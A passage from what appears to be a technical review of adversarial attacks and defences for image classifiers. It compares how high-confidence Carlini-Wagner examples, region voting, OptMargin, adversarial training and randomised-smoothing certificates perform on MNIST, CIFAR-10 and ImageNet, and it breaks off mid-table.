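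| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 look small partly because the defended network classified only 76.5% of clean images correctly. Its 68.6% accuracy under FGSM is about nine tenths of that. The defence made no difference against Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues also varied κ while keeping the attack the same. With the defence in place, fewer than 20% of Carlini-Wagner examples transferred when κ was below 10, but the defence stopped helping as κ rose further. This is better evidence for their explanation than the table, because the method of attack can't account for the difference.

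### What else changes with κ

The rows of the table differ in perturbation size as well as in method and confidence. On MNIST, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.1 changes each pixel by at most 0.1, so its L2 norm is at most 2.8. Wang and colleagues do not report perturbation sizes for κ = 40.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, measured how far Carlini-Wagner examples made on an undefended MNIST network were from the original images. For untargeted attacks, successful examples at κ = 30 had an average L2 distance of 2.37 and an average L∞ distance of 0.53. At κ = 50 these were 3.87 and 0.77. If the logits of Wang and colleagues' substitute were on a similar scale, their κ = 40 examples altered at least one pixel by more than five times as much as FGSM could. The defence may have failed against these examples because they were confident,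 because they were further from the original images, or both.

One comparison in the table comes closer to separating the effect of confidence from that of perturbation size. FGSM and the iterative attack had the same limit of 0.1 per pixel, and Wang and colleagues note that the iterative attack can produce more confident mistakes. On MNIST, the defended network was about as accurate against FGSM as against the iterative attack, at 96.2% and 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack reduced the defended network's accuracy by 6 percentage points more than FGSM did, but the difference was 11 points on the undefended network. Extra confidence within a fixed limit therefore seems to have helped the attacker little. The comparison is weak, though, because Wang and colleagues didn't report how confident either set of examples was, and examples made in several steps may fit the substitute too closely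 to transfer well.

DeepFool examples cut the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 34.1%, as low as FGSM did, which is harder to reconcile with the geometric argument. A minimum-distance example should barely cross the substitute's boundary, and Chen and colleagues found little transfer at κ = 0. Either the DeepFool examples overshot the boundary by more than DeepFool is designed to, or the target's boundary was often nearer to the images than the substitute's.

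Wang and colleagues describe their defence as similar to adversarial training and attribute its failure to that similarity. But they trained only on FGSM examples and did not test any network trained with the multi-step method, so their result applies to that method only by analogy.

### The second output as a detector

To deal with high-κ examples, Wang and colleagues have the network reject any image whose two outputs don't match the table of partners. An attacker who doesn't know about the second output changes only the first, so the second usually won't be the new class's partner.

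The test set for each κ contained 1,000 transferred Carlini-Wagner examples and 1,000 clean images. On MNIST, the detector's precision (the share of rejected images that were adversarial) was above 95%, and its recall (the share of adversarial images it rejected) was above 80%. On CIFAR-10, precision was above 75% and recall above 95%. Neither measure depended much on κ, and both stayed high even when the substitute had the same parameters as the target's first output.

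Detection therefore worked where boundary regularisation failed, at least against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. However, the precision figures come from a test set in which half of the images were adversarial, which is unusual. In a separate test on 10,000 clean images, the detector wrongly rejected 0.09% on MNIST and 3.92% on CIFAR-10. At the CIFAR-10 rate, if only one image in a hundred were adversarial and recall stayed at 95%, about four in five rejected images would be clean.

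A better-informed attacker can target both outputs. Wang and colleagues write this attack as a weighted sum of two losses, one that pulls the first output towards a wrong class and another that pulls the second towards that class's partner. They accept that this attack breaks the detector as described so far, so they add a "gradient lock", a block of layers that processes the second output's logits and multiplies the first output's logits by the result. The gradient for each output then depends on the other and passes through more layers, making it harder to adjust both outputs together.

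This version was tested on 100 MNIST images at each of nine values of κ from 0 to 40. When any wrong class counted as success, the informed attack succeeded on 8 images at κ = 0 and on none at higher κ. When the attack had to produce a chosen class, it never succeeded. Without the defence, the same attack almost always succeeded.

Such low figures are suspicious. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no perturbation limit, so in principle it could turn a 3 into an ordinary 8. The defended network labels 99.4% of clean MNIST images correctly and rejects very few, so it would accept most such images, with the right partner at the second output. A success rate of zero therefore suggests that the search got stuck, and is little evidence that there was nothing to find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the defence relies on gradient masking, and add that JSMA can still find adversarial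 examples when the attacker knows the network. These tests are poor evidence that the detector stops an informed attack, though it may stop a careless transfer attack.

### Distances between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured distance directly instead of relying on κ. They overshot their adversarially trained network's boundary with a one-step L2 version of FGSM, which has no confidence parameter, so an attacker can overshoot a defended boundary by taking a long enough step.

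They calculated the average separation of 0.63 between the undefended and defended boundaries without regard to which was further from the image, so it includes any images for which adversarial training brought the boundary closer. They then add this average to the distance to the first boundary to estimate the change needed to fool both networks, which can only match or overstate the true average. They also repeated the measurement towards the nearest test image of another class and towards random points, and adversarial training increased the separation in those directions too.

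Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with another form of one-step-removed training. They made 9,000 Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0 from 1,000 MNIST training images, added them to the training set with their correct labels, and retrained the network. A fresh Carlini-Wagner attack on the retrained network still succeeded every time, but its average L2 distance rose from 1.97 to 2.47. Training on examples at the old boundary had moved the boundary outwards by an average of about 0.5 in the directions this attack used.

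Transfer depends on more than the size of the change to an image. Tramèr and colleagues looked for sets of perpendicular directions in which a change of norm 5 would fool an undefended MNIST network. For a pair of fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per image on the substitute, and changes along 25 of these also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found an average of 15, and changes along only about 2 of these fooled the target, even though the changes were the same length.

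They also constructed a case in which two accurate classifiers are vulnerable to entirely different changes. The task was to tell 3s from 7s, with two central pixels altered so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier can't use the product of the two pixels, so it relied on the shape of the digit. A quadratic classifier can use the product, and an attacker could fool it by changing just those pixels. Neither classifier's adversarial examples fooled the other. In such a case, attacking the linear classifier with a larger κ would mostly push the image further in directions that don't affect the quadratic one.

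The case is artificial, and more than 60% of examples transferred between the two types of classifier when the pixels were not altered. But it qualifies the critics' argument, because extra overshoot on the substitute helps only to the extent that it also moves the image towards the target's boundary.

### Multi-step adversarial training

Sharma and Chen tested the case that Wang and colleagues left out. They attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.3 and released with an attack challenge. The challenge limited attackers to 0.3 per pixel, but Sharma and Chen dropped that limit. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 random test images by attacking undefended networks with the target's architecture, either one network or three at once. An example that fools three networks is more likely to exploit a weakness that a fourth one shares.

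The results below are for three substitutes, and any wrong label counts as a success. The elastic-net attack used β = 0.01. Distances are averages over successful examples.

| κ | Carlini-Wagner success | L2 | L∞ | Elastic-net success | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.70 | 0.42 | 39.9% | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 71.3% | 3.70 | 0.76 | 94.5% | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 99.1% | 5.60 | 0.94 | 99.6% | 5.84 | 1.00 |
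| 70 | 99.0% | 8.10 | 0.99 | 99.8% | 7.72 | 1.00 |

High-κ examples therefore fooled a multi-step adversarially trained network nearly every time. But Mądry and colleagues trained the network to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and every average L∞ in the table is above that limit, with most more than double it.

Sharma and Chen's only Carlini-Wagner results with an average L∞ distortion below 0.3 came from a single substitute at κ = 10, where the average was 0.16. Of these examples, 1.8% fooled the target. A copy of the target that they trained misclassified 1.8% of clean test images, so the attack may have had no effect. This doesn't rule out success with a much larger logit gap within the 0.3 limit, but their attack reached larger gaps only by exceeding that limit.

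The single-substitute results also give some support to the premise that raising κ increases overshoot. Raising κ from 50 to 70 increased the Carlini-Wagner attack's average L2 distance from 3.87 to 5.38 and its success rate from 46.9% to 89.7%. An image's distance to the substitute's boundary doesn't depend on κ, so if the perturbation's direction stayed roughly the same, most of the additional 1.5 was overshoot.

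These figures allow a rough estimate of how far multi-step training moved the boundary. About half of the examples fooled the target at an average distance of 3.87, so the target's boundary was typically somewhere near that distance in the directions that the attack chose. On their own undefended MNIST network, Chen and colleagues needed an average L2 change of 1.38 to reach the easiest wrong class. The difference is about 2.5, four times the separation of 0.63 that Tramèr and colleagues measured. The estimate could be well off, because the networks were different and the distances leave out failed examples. Still, it suggests that multi-step training moves the boundary considerably further than one-step training does, although an attacker with no limit on distance can cross it.

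#### Confidence or distance?

Sharma and Chen varied β as well as κ, which makes it possible to hold the required logit gap constant while the distance changes. With three substitutes and κ = 10, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.01 had these effects:

| β | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.7% | 23.5 | 1.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 14.1% | 20.7 | 2.09 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |

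Success rose sevenfold with no change in κ. The L2 and L∞ distances also rose, but the L1 distance fell, so whether the examples were further from the original depends on the norm. The attack concentrated a smaller total change in fewer pixels. This may have worked so well because the target had learned to resist small changes spread over the whole image rather than very large changes to a few pixels. Sharma and Chen conclude that, for transfer with little visible distortion, keeping the L1 norm small matters more than keeping the L2 or L∞ norm small.

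Comparing the two sets of substitutes comes closer to holding distance constant. Carlini-Wagner examples made on three networks with κ = 30 had average L2 and L∞ distances of 3.70 and 0.76, and 71.3% of them fooled the target. Those made on one network with κ = 50 had almost the same distances, 3.87 and 0.77, but only 46.9% succeeded. The choice of substitutes can therefore matter more than 20 points of κ. This doesn't show that confidence is useless, because a given κ on three networks isn't equivalent to the same κ on one.

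PGD has no confidence parameter, but it also fooled the target when ε was large enough. With three substitutes and ε = 0.8, untargeted PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the examples stopped near the substitute's boundary, the same kind of gradient-sign attack succeeded less than 2% of the time against a distilled network. But PGD pushed every pixel as far as the limit allowed, and its average L2 distance at ε = 0.8 was 13.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 50, which requires a logit gap and minimises distance, achieved the same success rate with less than half that distance. Sharma and Chen report obvious noise in the PGD images even at ε = 0.3, and in one case a larger ε seemed to turn a 1 into a 3.

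A cleaner experiment would fix the L2 and L∞ distances, make one set of examples with the largest logit gap possible at those distances and another with a deliberately small gap, and test both on the same target model. If only the large-gap set transferred, the logit gap would affect transfer independently of distance. If both sets transferred equally well, κ would be just a convenient way to make an attack perturb the input more.

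Very high κ again reduced success when the Carlini-Wagner attack had to produce a chosen class on three substitutes, from 92.9% at κ = 50 to 34.8% at κ = 70. With one substitute, success kept rising over the same range, from 51.5% to 75.8%. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that the search runs out of suitable images, since a gap of 70 in favour of one class is harder to achieve on three networks than on one.

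A defender might respond by training with a larger perturbation limit, ε. Sharma and Chen tried this with the same architecture and 40 PGD steps, increasing ε from 0.1 to 1.0. At ε = 0.3, the network classified 98.2% of clean images correctly and 91.1% under the PGD attack used for training. At ε = 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, the accuracy on MNIST of labelling every image "1". A different training schedule might allow training to succeed at an ε somewhat above 0.3.

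## Attacks with full access and no perturbation limit

An attacker with full access and no perturbation limit should always be able to fool a classifier, because the attacker can, if necessary, turn the image into a real example of another class. The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a defence. How much the attacker had to change the image, and whether a marginal mistake was enough, are more informative. Region voting illustrates the second question well because it is meant to correct marginal mistakes, including those an attacker computes on the defended network itself.

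### Region voting against its own network

Cao and Gong classified each new image by a vote over 1,000 random points in a cube around it. To choose the cube size r, they started from 0 and raised it by 0.01 at a time, comparing the vote's accuracy with that of the network alone on 5,000 clean images held back from training. They stopped when the vote became less accurate and kept the previous r, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. On clean test images the vote was as accurate as the network alone, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

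Although r is small, the sampled points are far from the centre of the cube. On MNIST, a random point in the cube differs from the centre by a root-mean-square of about 0.17 per pixel, or 4.8 in L2 distance, while the average targeted Carlini-Wagner example at κ = 0 is only 2.0 from the original image. Natural images keep their labels at the greater distance because a random direction is much less likely than the attacker's to reach a boundary within a short distance.

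Cao and Gong's attacker knows the network, r and the number of samples, but can't follow gradients through the vote because label counts change in jumps. Cao and Gong therefore attacked the underlying network and tested the resulting examples against the vote. This is in effect a transfer attack from a network to a smoothed version of itself, so how far an example overshoots the decision boundary matters again.

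The evaluation used 100 test images from each dataset and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack always fooled the network alone, but fooled the vote only 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. When any wrong class counted as success, the rates were 19% and 16%.

Attacks that changed the image more than necessary did better against the vote. On MNIST, JSMA altered an average of 72 pixels, while a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the number of changed pixels altered 19. Both always fooled the network, but JSMA fooled the vote 53% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner attack 19%. Cao and Gong suspect that larger changes move the image further past the boundary.

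For comparison, they adversarially trained networks on DeepFool examples. They had ruled out Mądry and colleagues' multi-step method because it reduces clean accuracy too much. The κ = 0 attack fooled these networks every time. Its average L2 change was 1.41 on MNIST, less than the 2.01 for the ordinary network, and 0.215 on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the ordinary network's 0.192. Chen and colleagues' similar retraining had increased the distance on MNIST, so training on minimum-distance examples doesn't reliably move the boundary outwards. It also didn't stop new minimum-distance examples in either experiment.

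### Raising κ and stretching the perturbation

Raising κ defeated the vote. On MNIST, the targeted attack succeeded every time at κ of around 20, with an average change 70% larger than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, succeeding every time required an average change about 100% larger. Cao and Gong note that some of the MNIST images no longer looked like the original digit, so these rates overstate the attack's real success.

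But the increases of 70% and 100% also overstate how much further an attacker has to move an image, because they apply one κ to every image. Cao and Gong tried values of κ up to 40 and kept the smallest successful change for each image and target class. This attack also succeeded every time, at an average L2 distance of 2.65 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10. The equivalent attack on the network alone needed 2.01 and 0.18, so voting made the attacker move the image 32% and 44% further.

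Their other attack keeps the direction of a κ = 0 perturbation and lengthens it. If δ is the original change, the new image is

x″ = x + (1 + α)δ,

with any pixel that leaves the range from 0 to 1 set to the nearer end. On MNIST, success peaked at 64% with α = 1, which doubles the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the best version started from an attack that minimises the L∞ norm and reached 85% at α = 1.8. Lengthening the perturbation further reduced success, because the image passed through the target class's region and came out in another. An attacker who would accept any wrong label might lose less this way.

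Raising the confidence worked better here than raising the perturbation, although Wang and colleagues wrote as though either would do. Doubling the MNIST perturbation fooled the vote 64% of the time, while κ = 20 fooled it every time with a smaller average change. A search at a higher κ starts afresh and can turn towards the interior of the target region, but a stretched perturbation continues along a line that the attacker chose only because it reached the boundary quickly.

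### Asking for depth instead of confidence

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, attacked region voting without asking for confidence at all. Their attack, OptMargin, looks for an image that the network misclassifies at 20 nearby points at once. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σᵢ max( Z(x′ + vᵢ)_y − max_{j≠y} Z(x′ + vᵢ)_j , −κ ), with κ = 0,

where y is the true class and the sum runs over the 20 points. Nineteen of the vᵢ are random perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the last is zero, which includes x′ itself. Each term reaches its floor as soon as some other class draws level with the true one, so a bare mistake at every point is enough.

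OptMargin's 19 vectors have a root-mean-square length of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, where He and colleagues use the 0-to-255 scale. By the same measure, a typical point in the vote's cube is about 0.17 from the centre on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10, so OptMargin tests points well beyond most of the ones the defender samples. Although the defender samples new points each time while the attacker's stay fixed, a classifier that mislabels 19 distant points in unrelated directions probably mislabels most of the space between them too.

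He et al. tested 100 images from each dataset on an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one, each with and without voting. They kept Cao and Gong's values of r but sampled 100 points instead of 1,000. All the attacks were untargeted. The table gives the share of images still classified correctly.

| Defence | MNIST, κ = 0 | MNIST, OptMargin | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, κ = 0 | CIFAR-10, OptMargin | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
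|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Region voting | 95% | 1% | 16% | 71% | 5% | 16% |
| PGD training | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 6% | 55% |
| Both | 89% | 10% | 54% | 79% | 5% | 55% |

Voting corrected most κ = 0 examples, as Cao and Gong had found, but almost no OptMargin examples. Adding PGD training barely helped. In a small trial on ImageNet, voting kept 64% accuracy against κ = 0 examples, close to its 66% on clean images, but only 16% against OptMargin. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* also reports that randomness helped against attackers with partial knowledge, but that none of the randomised defences in its 2018 tests stopped an attacker with full access.

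The cost of these attacks appears in the next table, as success on the network alone and average root-mean-square distortion over successful examples.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, PGD-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 100%, 0.073 | 100%, 0.088 | 100%, 0.824 | 100%, 3.83 |
| OptMargin | 100%, 0.158 | 100%, 0.168 | 100%, 1.13 | 100%, 4.08 |
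| κ = 40 | 100%, 0.214 | 28%, 0.391 | 100%, 2.86 | 73%, 37.4 |

On the ordinary networks, OptMargin needed about a quarter less distortion than κ = 40 on MNIST and 60% less on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show that it needs less than a well-chosen κ would. He and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate values would reduce distortion, with some loss of robustness, and they did not test κ = 40 examples against the vote. On MNIST, OptMargin more than doubled the distortion of the κ = 0 attack, whereas Cao and Gong's untargeted attack with κ tuned for each image raised the average L2 distance by only 17%, from 1.35 to 1.58. The networks differ, but OptMargin's 19 points may have been further out than necessary.

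OptMargin shows that an attacker can get past the vote without specifying a large logit gap. The image needs to be far enough inside the wrong region. It may also have a sizeable logit gap, but He and colleagues don't report one, and the objective doesn't reward it.

### High confidence against PGD-trained networks

Against PGD training without voting, even lower-confidence examples are enough. The κ = 0 attack always worked, while the κ = 40 attack worked on 28% of MNIST images and 73% of CIFAR-10 images. The critics' argument, which would suggest the reverse, applies only to examples made against a different boundary.

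The low success rates for κ = 40 don't show that the defence works either. He et al. explain that the standard program for this attack returns nothing unless it reaches the required gap, even if it finds a less confident misclassification on the way. Every image on which the κ = 40 attack failed could still have a nearby adversarial example, and the κ = 0 results suggest that it did.

A gap of 40 was probably much harder to reach on the PGD-trained networks because their logits change more slowly. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, going from κ = 0 to κ = 40 added about 2.0 to the average distortion, or 0.44 in L2, so the gap grew by roughly 90 logits per unit of L2 distance. On the PGD-trained network, it added about 33.6, or 7.3 in L2, so the gap grew by only 5 to 6 logits per unit. These figures are rough because the distortions leave out failed attempts and the two searches may follow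 different paths. The successful κ = 40 examples on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network changed pixel values by about 15% of their full range (root mean square).

PGD training increased the distortion needed for the κ = 0 attack. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.824 to 3.83, a factor of 4.6. On MNIST it rose by only 20%, although the networks had trained against a much larger L∞ limit there. Part of the reason may be that this attack minimises the L2 norm, not the L∞ norm used in training. The results therefore don't test the protection that PGD training aims to give within its L∞ limit, where these networks do much better.

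Sharma and Chen's transferred MNIST examples, made with one substitute, had to move an average of 3.87 in L2 to fool a PGD-trained network about half the time. He et al. used the architecture from the same challenge and always succeeded at an average of 2.46. Some of the distance that PGD training seems to add therefore comes from transferred examples moving in less effective directions, which an attacker with full access can avoid.

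### Distances in random directions

A minimum-distance attack measures the distance to the boundary along the shortest path it can find. Voting depends on ordinary directions, which He and colleagues measured separately. They moved outwards from each image along random, mutually perpendicular directions until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. On MNIST they searched forwards and backwards along 784 directions, for 1,568 searches per image, and checked the label every 0.02 in root-mean-square distance. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 directions and steps of 2.

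Moving a short distance from a κ = 0 example in most directions led back to the original class, which is why a vote corrects these examples. The median distance from an OptMargin example to a boundary was greater than the typical distance to the vote's sampled points, so many of those points stayed in the wrong region. On the MNIST networks, the original class was also less prominent among the classes surrounding OptMargin examples. A sampled point that left the wrong region could land in a second wrong one, adding a vote for another wrong class instead of the true one.

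Natural images were even farther from decision boundaries than OptMargin examples. He et al. trained another network on the distances to these boundaries and the neighbouring classes, and it distinguished natural images from OptMargin examples with 90.4% accuracy on MNIST. They left open whether an attack could imitate these properties of natural images.

PGD training moved the boundaries further from natural images in random directions on CIFAR-10, but closer on MNIST. Yet the κ = 0 attack needed larger perturbations on both datasets after PGD training. A defence can therefore look better or worse depending on the direction in which one measures the distance to the boundary.

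This may explain an odd result in the first of the two tables, which shows that two defences meant to regularise the boundary can interfere with each other. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, adding the vote lowered accuracy on FGSM examples from 94% to 54%, although the vote still classified all 100 clean images correctly. FGSM has already shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, and random noise of the same size may be enough to carry the image over one of the nearer boundaries.

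### Randomised smoothing

Region voting comes with no guarantee about which attacks it stops. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, mention it as an earlier heuristic and prove a guarantee for a closely related method. Randomised smoothing replaces the cube with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, added independently to every pixel value. If f is the network, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of the image:

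g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases R to 1.16.

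One proof uses a Lipschitz bound. For any network f, define a class's score as Φ⁻¹ of its probability under the noise. This score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. If an attacker moves the image by d, the leading class's score falls by at most d/σ and any other class's score rises by at most d/σ. The lead shrinks by at most 2d/σ, so the leading class stays ahead as long as d is less than R.

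In an ordinary network, a logit gap of κ guarantees an overshoot of only κ/K past the decision boundary, where K is the gap's Lipschitz constant and is usually huge or unknown. Smoothing gives a score whose Lipschitz constant is known and modest, so higher confidence does guarantee a greater distance from the boundary. Confidence here means how consistently the base classifier f labels noisy copies of the input, and the formula doesn't use f's logits or softmax probabilities.

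Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger L2 radius from p_A and p_B alone. The worst case is a network with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's direction. Smoothing doesn't change the predictions of a linear two-class classifier, and R equals the distance to its boundary.

In practice, nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. They took one minus that limit as the upper limit for p_B, and made no prediction if the lower limit was one half or less. The procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, it can certify a radius of only about 4σ.

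The base network must also classify noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, whereas Cao and Gong did not retrain the network. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers predicted the right class with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test images. At radii of 1, 2 and 3, the best results were 37%, 19% and 12%. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The classifier that achieved the 49% result was right on 67% of clean images, and the one that achieved the 12% result was right on 44%. An L2 change of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel value by 255, or a hundred of them by about 25 each.

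### Certificates for wrong answers

The proof of the radius formula nowhere assumes that the leading class is correct. An adversarial example far enough inside a wrong region should therefore earn a certificate of its own. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built the Shadow Attack to find such examples. For a wrong class t it minimises

L̄(x + δ, t) + λ_c C(δ) + λ_tv TV(δ) + λ_s D(δ).

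L̄ is the average cross-entropy loss for class t over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. Minimising it favours images whose whole neighbourhood the network assigns to t, much as OptMargin does with its 20 points. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C penalises an overall shift in colour, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that differ between the red, green and blue channels. The λs are weights. The attack does not limit the L2 or L∞ norm, so a smooth change, such as gradual shading, can be large in both.

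The attack found an adversarial example for every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. Ghiasi and colleagues then compared the certified radii of natural and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
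| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues say that attacked images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones in every setting, but their figures show this only on CIFAR-10 and at the lowest noise level on ImageNet. At higher noise levels, the attacked ImageNet images had much smaller radii than natural ones. To save time, they tried only ten target classes per ImageNet image, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

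These radii are minimum overshoots, because an example with a radius of 0.65 is at least 0.65 from any boundary of the smoothed classifier. They also put a lower bound on how far the attack moved the image. If the classifier gives one label throughout a ball around the original and another throughout a ball around the adversarial example, the balls can't overlap, so the two images must be at least the sum of the radii apart. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this sum averages about 1.1.

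The attack also worked on networks trained by CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies labels against L∞ changes by calculating how far a change of size ε can shift the values in each layer. On a family of small CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a certified wrong label, while 28% of natural images received a certified right label. When Ghiasi and colleagues targeted the label alone, the share of attacks that failed to produce a certified mistake rose by roughly half, which would leave almost no certified mistakes on these networks. Examples made just to change a label are seldom far enough from the decision boundary to be certified, so the attacker has to search for that distance explicitly.

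### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a picture "truck" with a certified radius of 0.65. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, it would also return "truck" for every picture within an L2 distance of 0.65. If someone made the picture from a photograph that the classifier labels "deer", they must have changed the photograph by at least 0.65. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the picture shows a truck or that nobody has altered it, and it doesn't cover larger changes, however natural they look. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that a certificate on one of their attacked images is "still technically correct".

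Certificates are easier to interpret on a test set, where the true labels are known. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, no L2 change smaller than 0.5 can make it return a different class. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker may still be able to force it to abstain by moving the image to where the top two classes are nearly tied. In use, the classifier receives only the possibly altered image, and nobody knows the true label.

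Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their critique of certified defences on this difference. They argue that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with another label, and that this image may be an adversarial example or its label may be the correct one. As an extreme case, they imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34, and the certificates would be worthless. They accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii, but regard this as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. Ghiasi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are a clear exception.

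Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that an incomplete guarantee is better than none. They agree that it can improve security, but expect users to mistake "certified" for "safe" and neglect other precautions. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search. They object to how people present and use certificates, not to the theorem itself.

A certificate in one norm can be weak in another. By a conversion that Cullen and colleagues give, an L2 radius of R rules out L∞ attacks only up to R/√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers L∞ changes only up to 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale. Covering the usual limit of 8 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares L∞ attacks with L2 certificates of the same numerical size,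 and describes this as a consistency check, not a proof of coverage.

Other recent work tries to enlarge the certified radius. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise whose strength varies by direction, and reports 97% certified accuracy on MNIST at an L2 radius of 2.25. That radius is larger than the average perturbation of 2.01 that Cao and Gong's targeted κ = 0 attack needed against an ordinary network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius that accounts for the base network's Lipschitz continuity. This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' proof that their radius is the largest possible when nothing is known about the network beyond the class probabilities.

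Researchers are also trying to reduce the computation that certification requires. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates the radius with a surrogate model instead of sampling afresh for each image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) trains a faster substitute to imitate a certificate that is slow to compute, and limits how often the substitute wrongly approves an input. That limit is an average over ordinary inputs, so it doesn't guarantee the result for each input and may not hold for inputs that an attacker selects.

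## Benchmarks with a fixed perturbation limit

Most benchmarks report robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit ε, so a high-confidence example counts only if it is within ε of the original image.

### Accuracy inside the trained limit

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their networks with the same perturbation limits, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their training attack, PGD, started from a random point in the box around each image. It took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

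The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly. Under the strongest attack, which ran 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts, it classified 89.3% correctly. An ordinary network of the same design scored 6.4% under one-step FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the defended network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A network of the same design without adversarial training scored 95.2% and 3.5% on the same tests.

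The CIFAR-10 network did far better on images it had trained on. Its average loss on PGD versions of the training images was 0.0218, equivalent to a typical probability of 98% for the correct class. A network a tenth as wide had a training loss of 1.11, about fifty times as high, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 2 points lower, at 43.7%. Much of the wide network's error inside the limit therefore comes from a failure to generalise, since training removed nearly all the mistakes that PGD could find around the training images but not those around new images.

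Mądry and colleagues also looked for isolated pockets of high loss within the perturbation limit. For five test images from each dataset, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and recorded the final loss. The values clustered tightly with no outliers, and they were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. If training had removed the marginal adversarial examples but left very confident ones nearby, some runs should have ended at a far higher loss. However, ten images are a small sample, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient search could miss an isolated maximum.

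### Raising κ to 50 inside the box

They also ran PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, once at an ordinary setting and once with κ = 50. The table gives the MNIST network's accuracy with ε = 0.3. In the transfer columns, the attacker made the examples on a separately trained copy of the network or on a network with a different architecture.

| Attack | Full access | Transfer from a copy | Transfer from another architecture |
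|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
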